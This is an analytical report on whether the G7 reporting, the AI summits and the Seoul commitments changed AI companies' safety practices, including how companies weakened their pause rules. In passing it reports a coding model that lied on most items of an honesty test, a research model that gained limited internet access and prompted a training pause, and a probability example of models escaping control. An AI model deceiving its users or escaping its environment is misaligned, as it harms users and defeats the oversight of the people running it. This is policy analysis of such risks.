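The best evidence of an effect is more modest. In OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. They had no obvious reason to invent this, and a questionnaire could plausibly cause such a change. It doesn't follow that better communication led anyone to test a model differently.

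European law, rather than the G7 code, may explain much of what the reports describe. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that must prepare for a law can reuse the paperwork for the G7, and its report will then describe practices that the code did not cause.

The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's report at 23 pages and that of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, at 10. Brookings (2026), the American think tank that published the analysis, concluded that the flexible format had encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part, but had also made comparison difficult and left companies unsure who the reports were for.

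The OECD released a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's 100 largest companies say about AI risks, calls it an improvement but finds that it still doesn't ask which risks an organisation faces, or which of its precautions deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe an impressive process for managing risk without naming any risks.

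The G7 process has mostly added documents from companies that were already publishing a fair amount. Seven of the 16 White House signatories have reported to the OECD at least once. Those seven averaged about two-thirds in Wang and colleagues' scoring, compared with just over 40% for the nine that have never reported.

Grading the reports, as Mündges and Park did for the EU's disinformation code, could put pressure on the rest. Participants told the OECD they strongly objected to any ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The first worry is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But as long as nobody grades the reports, a company that files ten vague pages gets the same recognition as one that explains where its safeguards failed.

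## Did the AI summits produce the safety frameworks they asked for?

The AI summits asked companies for a safety framework by a set date, so their results are easier to judge than those of G7 reporting, which let companies write as much or as little about risk as they liked. Four summits have taken place, at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, seventeen had no safety framework when the Seoul summit opened. Nine of them had published one by March 2025, mostly within weeks of the deadline. This is the best evidence that an AI summit changed what companies did, though the change was mainly in what they published.

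### Bletchley's request

In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary asked seven leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The government asked about nine areas, including monitoring misuse. The most important area for what came later was deciding in advance what to do as models become more dangerous.

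The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* dates the policies to 27 October, the same day officials published a list of 42 recommended practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the two and concluded that the companies were not meeting the government's standard. But the companies presumably wrote their policies before the final list existed, so the review describes their starting point rather than their response to the list. Repeating the review a year later would have been a good test of Bletchley's influence.

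Companies quickly published the documents requested for the summit, though the requests were modest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues counted six companies that published on the day. MIRI thought that most of the requests were fine but that company policies could not address some of the most important problems at all.

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rather than from the Bletchley summit. METR proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, the same month as the British request. OpenAI announced on 26 October, the day before the policies came out, that it was working on something similar, and published it in December. The summit may have hurried that announcement, but British officials otherwise seem to have asked more companies to adopt an idea that was already circulating.

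### The promise to let governments test first

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, ended the summit by announcing that "like-minded countries and AI companies" had agreed to test new models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute would do the testing. Nobody published the agreement's terms, and UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

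The Center for AI Safety, summarising a Politico investigation, reported that by the following spring only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without sharing it first. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, complained that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country, and said that Meta mainly dealt with the American institute.

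Testing began in late 2024, when the British and American institutes examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the British institute access, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its pledge. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies at about the same time.

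The delay fits the earlier prediction that new institutions are slow to affect companies. Because the promise was not written down, nobody could show that Google had broken it, and Anthropic and OpenAI could start testing a year late without missing a deadline.

### What Seoul asked for

The text of the Seoul commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs. Beyond the framework and the pause commitment, it calls for companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Governments and other trusted outsiders should have a say in the thresholds. Companies must also explain what part outsiders play in checking whether they follow the framework. A note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is a demanding standard if taken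 literally.

In another passage, the companies commit to eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges. These cover the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, so this part of the Seoul text added nothing for the companies that had already signed those.

The commitments contain some loopholes. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that none of them needed a framework.

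The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The group was much more international than the White House one, with companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that most leading Chinese companies were missing. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the frameworks fell due.

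### Who published, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows which signatories have a framework and which don't. The table adds the date each framework first appeared.

| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul (21 May 2024) | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Between Seoul and the deadline (10 February 2025) | Naver and Magic (summer 2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft (February 2025) |
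| Later | xAI (draft dated 20 February 2025, final version in August), Nvidia (by March 2025) |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nvidia may belong one row higher because it published its policy within weeks of signing. Magic, unusually, published its policy about half a year before it signed anything.

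The bottom row has barely changed. METR named these six companies in December 2025, and a paper revised in March 2026 named the same six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had not published a framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to regulators, so it may have one that the public can't read.

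Of these companies, Inflection, IBM and Samsung have better excuses than Mistral and Zhipu. Inflection's founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before Seoul. IBM and Samsung, unlike Mistral and Zhipu, were not competing to build the most capable models.

Companies that published frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the latest numbered 3.4. Meta has issued a second version of its own under a new name. The Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Some of these updates weakened earlier promises.

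### How much of this was Seoul's doing?

Three companies published their first safety framework in the eight months before the Seoul summit. At that pace, about four more would have done so by the end of March 2025. Nine did, so the summit might explain about five of them. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit. If it did so because the summit was coming, the pace without the summit's influence was slower, and the estimate rises to about seven.

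This assumes the pace would have stayed the same, and it might not have. Each new framework gave other companies a model to copy, and lawmakers in California and Brussels were working on rules that would require such documents.

The timing of the frameworks is stronger evidence of the summits' influence than the share of signatories that published one. After Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024, no other signatory produced a first framework for about half a year. Seven then did between early February and March 2025, and no others had followed by the March 2026 count. Pending laws can explain why a company would want a framework, but not why Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs within the same few days. The EU's obligations were six months away, and California's governor had vetoed the state's bill the previous September.

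The deadline may have affected only when companies published their frameworks. Microsoft, for example, might have been planning to publish in the spring and moved the date up to have something to show in Paris. This seems less likely for Cohere, whose framework is mostly about risks to its business customers and which seems unlikely to have written about severe risks without the deadline.

The White House signatories offer a rough comparison group. Ten of the 16 also signed the Seoul commitments, and six did not (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI).

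| White House signatories | Framework before Seoul | Framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that also signed at Seoul | 3 | 8 |
| 6 that did not | 0 | 0 |

The method from the earlier example of ten signatories and ten non-signatories gives an estimated effect of 50 percentage points, because the share with a framework rose from 30% to 80% among signatories and stayed at zero among non-signatories. This overstates the effect of signing at Seoul. Most of the six non-signatories don't build frontier models, so few of them would have had any reason to write a framework even if they had signed.

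The estimated effect of signing at Seoul is zero among Chinese developers, since neither the three that signed nor DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not, have published a safety framework. The outside experts who grade companies' frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's index gave Zhipu, a signatory, the same D− as Alibaba. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies made parallel safety promises through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. Still, signing seems to have mattered only where somebody would notice if the company didn't follow through. British and American campaigners and journalists were watching Meta and Microsoft much more closely than Zhipu.

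Developers also discussed their frameworks between the summits. McDermid, a professor at the University of York who works on AI safety, describes a conference that the British institute led in Berkeley in November 2024, where major developers presented the frameworks they were preparing. Presenting to competitors three months before the deadline probably helped keep it in their minds.

### Do the frameworks contain what Seoul asked for?

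A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out the difficult parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 frameworks contain certain elements, three of which closely match the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks in much more detail. The table compares the two assessments.

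| Company | Capability thresholds | Would halt deployment | Would halt development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
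| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three elements, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The summit could therefore have prompted at most three complete frameworks, from G42, Meta and Microsoft, or four if Google DeepMind's was a response to the coming summit.

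Even the complete frameworks had conditions. Under Google's framework, the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised security only as far as it was "commercially practicable". The Seoul text contains neither exception. Google's condition is defensible for risks where precautions work only if every company takes them, and the earlier two-company game would suggest that some risks are like this. Meta's condition lets the company decide how much security is worth paying for, as it would have done without the promise.

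The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) said that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment in public. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Six of the original signatories had published no framework, or only a different kind of document, so most of the Fs were probably for missing frameworks rather than poor ones.

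The tracker and METR's list both show about six companies doing what they had promised, but not the same six. The Midas Project, a watchdog, counted Meta among the failures, although Meta's framework has all the elements METR looked for. The Midas Project was judging whether the thresholds were any good, and it found all of them vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

### How good are they?

Stelling and Murray worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Their team used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is in charge. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (an exemplary treatment), and two others reviewed the scores. Saying that the company "may" do something earned a lower score than saying that it "will".

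The scores run from Cohere's 8% to Anthropic's 34%, with a median of 18%. The three companies that published before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published afterwards average about 16%. The gap suggests that the documents the summit added were mostly thin. It doesn't show that the deadline made anyone's framework worse, because the early companies have had longer to revise their frameworks and have larger safety teams.

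Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. Their abstract gives 51% and their results give 54%. The difference comes from risk analysis, where one table puts the best achievable score at 28% and another at 39%. OpenAI's own framework scored 28% there, and the combined score should be higher unless OpenAI was best on every criterion, so 54% is probably the right figure. With either figure, a company could nearly triple the median score by adopting what is already in other companies' frameworks.

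The easiest gains are in governance, where the median company scores 20% and combining the best practices would score 75%. Only Anthropic describes anyone resembling an executive with overall responsibility for risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks score zero for internal audit. Banks and airlines have long employed risk executives and internal auditors, and AI companies could presumably hire them without any scientific advances.

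One possible source of bias in the scores is that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. Companies may simply score better when they take advice from people who know what the assessors want. The same problem would arise with any published scoring system, including an official one.

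Under this scoring, a firm that sets its thresholds far too high can still get credit for having them. The Future of Life Institute tried to find out whether companies had put their frameworks into practice. By mid-2026, two years after the Seoul summit, it recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answers to a survey.

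### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues chose this standard because investors, regulators and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies, and to show how far current practice falls short. They concede that the standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in a young industry.

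One objection is that the aviation industry developed its rules through decades of crashes, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI. A nuclear operator can estimate how often a valve fails, but an AI company has no such record for models helping people make biological weapons, so any precise probabilities in its framework would be mostly made up. On this view, the 34% reflects how new AI is rather than carelessness at Anthropic.

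Stelling and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. If some AI disasters would be irreversible, the industry can't rely on learning from them as aviation did, and needs to specify more in advance. That is a good reason to want better frameworks, but it doesn't show that anyone can write them yet. Comparing AI companies with each other is therefore more useful than measuring how far they fall short of 100%, since nobody can call a practice premature when a competitor already follows it.

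Some of the low scores show that the frameworks fall short of what the companies promised at Seoul, even without a comparison to nuclear power. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The companies had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold had been crossed, but many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure.

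### Safety institutes and a scientific report

The summits also led governments to create AI safety institutes. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley and announced partnerships with a new American institute and with Singapore. Other countries followed. By the Paris summit the institutes had formed a network of ten members, and those of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were jointly testing models from Google and Mistral for weaknesses related to language and culture, according to MLex.

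The summit deserves only part of the credit for the British institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had set up the taskforce earlier in 2023, so the staff, money and plan predated the summit. Bletchley added a public promise of access to the companies' models, though, as we saw, the promise had little effect for a year. The summit also gave other governments a reason to copy the institute.

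The institutes have since produced some of the clearest changes in what developers do. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The change was small, but it was made to the product itself. It happened because skilled people had access to the system. A meeting can arrange that kind of work but is not a substitute for it.

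The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report is useful to officials who need a common account of the science. It probably has little influence on developers, because it summarises published research and the leading companies did much of that research themselves.

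Governments did not keep all their own promises. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government said that these countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons. The Paris summit produced none. Companies were supposed to set their own thresholds with advice from governments, but had to choose them mostly alone.

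### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, public services and jobs. American Vice-President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The frameworks were due that week, but METR, The Midas Project and other outsiders did most of the checking.

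A forum that moves to a new country each year depends on each new host to care about what companies promised the last one. As host of the Paris summit, France was unlikely to read out the names of companies that had not published their frameworks, because this might have embarrassed Mistral, the French government's favourite AI company.

The New Delhi summit no longer asked companies for promises about severe risks. Its two company commitments were to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models better in different languages and cultural settings. Both are worthwhile, because officials need the usage data to learn which jobs AI is changing, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi.

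The leading companies had already started on both commitments before the summit. Anthropic had published reports on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. OpenAI had also released a test of models' knowledge of Indian languages and culture three months before the summit, and the safety institutes had begun joint testing across languages a year earlier. Because these companies can keep their New Delhi promises by continuing their existing work, further reports from Anthropic or OpenAI would hardly show that the summit had an effect. It would be stronger evidence if a signatory that had published nothing on usage before February 2026 has begun to do so since.

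## Did AI companies keep their commitments when keeping them became costly?

At Seoul, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks and to stop work on any model whose severe risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Writing a framework takes some staff time, but stopping work on a promising model could make a company lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since rewritten the rules that would have made them stop, and none of them appears to have abandoned a model because of the promise. They have held back some valuable work, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with Seoul.

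### How the rules for stopping changed

For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared the older wording of the four companies' frameworks with the wording that replaced it.

| Company | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Pause the scaling" of models if safety measures fall behind (2023) | Delay if it has a significant lead, or to match competitors that all have strong safety measures (2026) |
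| OpenAI | Deploy only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards (2023) | Halt development at the highest danger level until it has specified safeguards, but with an exception for competitors' behaviour (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" deployment or development (2024) | No commitment to pause (2025 and 2026) |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level, "Do not release" at the high level (2025) | "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" (2026) |

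Anthropic's original promise was the strongest. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research institute in London, explains that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception tied to other developers was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would have consulted governments first.

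In October 2024, five months after Seoul, Anthropic made the exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, requires the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that is dramatically speeding up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.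 In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It must then do at least as well.

Anthropic's commitment to pause doesn't cover a close race with one careless competitor, where keeping such a promise would hurt the company most. In cases outside the commitment, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

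OpenAI's change is smaller than the table suggests. Its old rule already judged models with their safeguards in place, so the company could release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. The important addition in April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

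Google DeepMind weakened its rule on pausing in steps. In May 2024 the company said it "would" pause, in February 2025 it said it "may" pause, and from September 2025 its framework no longer mentioned a pause. The company still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model externally. It can lower its security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

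Under Meta's first framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model", so a model could hardly qualify if a competitor had already released something equally dangerous. In the 2026 version, a model can also reach that level if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. The critical level now covers more models, but Meta no longer promises to stop when a model reaches it.

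It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul promise. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and they may set their thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". A company could argue that a competitor's release is one of these factors, but then the promise restrains a company only while nobody else is taking the same risk, which makes it much weaker than most people would have understood in May 2024.

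### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Index, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI probably got a C, as shown in the table. The text lists a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. Google DeepMind also got a C, Meta a D+, and Zhipu and Alibaba each a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

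The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and not every reviewer graded every subject. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The choice of indicators also reflects these concerns, since they include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add safety controls themselves.

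The institute's politics matter much less to its finding that the four companies "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. But the phrase describes all four the same way, even though OpenAI still has a rule for halting development and Google DeepMind has none.

Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The Index's sheet for those commitments still listed Meta's framework as substantially implemented two months after Meta removed the word "Stop" from it. A company could make its framework easier to implement by removing the demanding parts, without its entry on this sheet looking any worse.

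### Why the companies changed their rules

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the earlier two-company game, this is the company that gets nothing because it tests while its rival skips testing. Anthropic still publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

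Google DeepMind similarly argues that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI wrote that if a competitor released a model without safeguards, this would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

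Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, but it could probably see that choice coming. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 came out two weeks later. A complete rewrite must have taken longer than that, so this model can't have caused it, but the general trend was clear.

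The best argument for the change came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky said the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a company that would lose a fortune if a test found dangerous capabilities has a strong reason to hope the test finds none, and to design it accordingly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky added that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

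Anthropic has replaced the old promise with reports on the risks of its models, published every three to six months. It says it will admit when a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report. These rules constrain how Anthropic decides, and staff may be more honest about danger if admitting it no longer stops the company's work, but the reports will reduce the danger only if somebody acts on them.

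The Index's reviewers were unimpressed, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Gallagher, who works with The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, accepts much of Anthropic's diagnosis, including that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but concludes that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

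Anthropic's reasons for dropping its unconditional promise also applied when it made the promise. It had competitors in 2023, and more of them when it signed at Seoul. It now has more to lose by keeping the promise than it did then, and the penalty for dropping it seems to have been small. About five months after dropping it, Anthropic still ranked first in an index whose publisher wants the promise restored.

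### Is it safe to match a careless competitor?

Companies justify conditions like these with the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI (2025), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

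If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company may achieve little by blocking the same help in its own. But to justify relaxing its safeguards for this reason, the second company has to know that the other model is that capable, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully add to the total risk.

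Companies struggle to establish the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. The second is no easier to establish, because companies keep many safeguards secret. A company also has a financial incentive to think its competitors are careless.

The third depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

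- The attacker knows about the unprotected model.
- The attacker can switch to it easily.
- Using both models together would give the attacker no extra help.

They doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

The argument mostly fails for accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's suicide, because the harm grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. Each company that lowers its standards therefore adds to the harm.

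It also fails for models that might escape human control. Suppose six companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The sixth company adds only about 0.95 percentage points and can truthfully call its contribution small, but so can the other five. Williams and colleagues warn that risk could build up this way unnoticed, or that one careless company could lead the rest to lower their standards at once.

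OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer sets a low minimum standard, because the least responsible company in the industry determines it. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Rules that gave way at release

xAI's lapse is the clearest one documented, because its rule set a numerical limit. Under the framework it published in August 2025, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. That is a weak excuse, because a coding model that acts on its own can do more damage by deceiving its user than a model that only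 chats. xAI's framework also allows that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks found by a particular test, so the limit was less firm than it looked.

Google's case concerns a late or missing safety report. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked where they were, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the release, it published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, the public used an undocumented model for seven days. Even a short delay matters because a safety report is meant to inform people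 before they rely on the model.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two writers who follow the company closely, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

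Commercial interest is the most plausible explanation in all three cases. Each company had a competitive product ready and interpreted its rules in the way that allowed release. These accounts come from a watchdog that looks for violations, and none shows that a model was dangerous. But if the companies had treated their frameworks as constraints, we would expect them to have held back a release in at least some of the doubtful cases.

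Anthropic has reported smaller lapses. In the first year of its policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few outsiders would have discovered them. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The change was reasonable, but it also made the deadline easier to meet.

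### When companies held back

Anthropic did take the more cautious course in one doubtful case, giving Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. The best explanation is the company's own framework, which specified those protections and when to use them. Anthropic had adopted that framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves little credit. Adding safeguards to a product also costs much less than shelving it.

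The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 were more costly. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human help, sometimes for less than $50. Anthropic limited access to the model and later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

The Seoul promise is also a poor explanation for the restriction of Mythos. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover cyberattacks, so it did not require the restriction. Anthropic covers them in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law. It also had its own reasons to be careful, since attackers could have used Mythos against Anthropic, its customers and its suppliers. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, likewise seems to have worked better on accidents, which harm the companies themselves,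 than on pollution.

Governments imposed some of the other restraint. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The Fable 5 suspension was temporary, and a newer version was publicly available by November. Cases like these are easy to mistake for voluntary caution in a list of delayed models.

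Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The decision was costly and based on a stated principle, but that principle was not in the Seoul commitments.

OpenAI's two pauses are the closest match to what companies promised at Seoul. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, which suggests that the company had found its own procedures inadequate. In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

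OpenAI paused in September because something had gone wrong, not because a test had shown that a model was above a threshold. The incident explains the pause better than any pledge does, and it also led to lasting changes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had promised in the Seoul commitments two years earlier to manage severe risks. Those commitments may have made it easier for staff to argue for a pause, but there is no public evidence that they did.

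The September pause also weakens the claim that a company can't stop unless its competitors do too. OpenAI stopped for 11 days without waiting for anyone else. The claim is more convincing for a long pause. A company can repair a faulty barrier in two weeks, but keeping the Seoul promise might mean waiting years for a scientific advance that nobody knows how to make.

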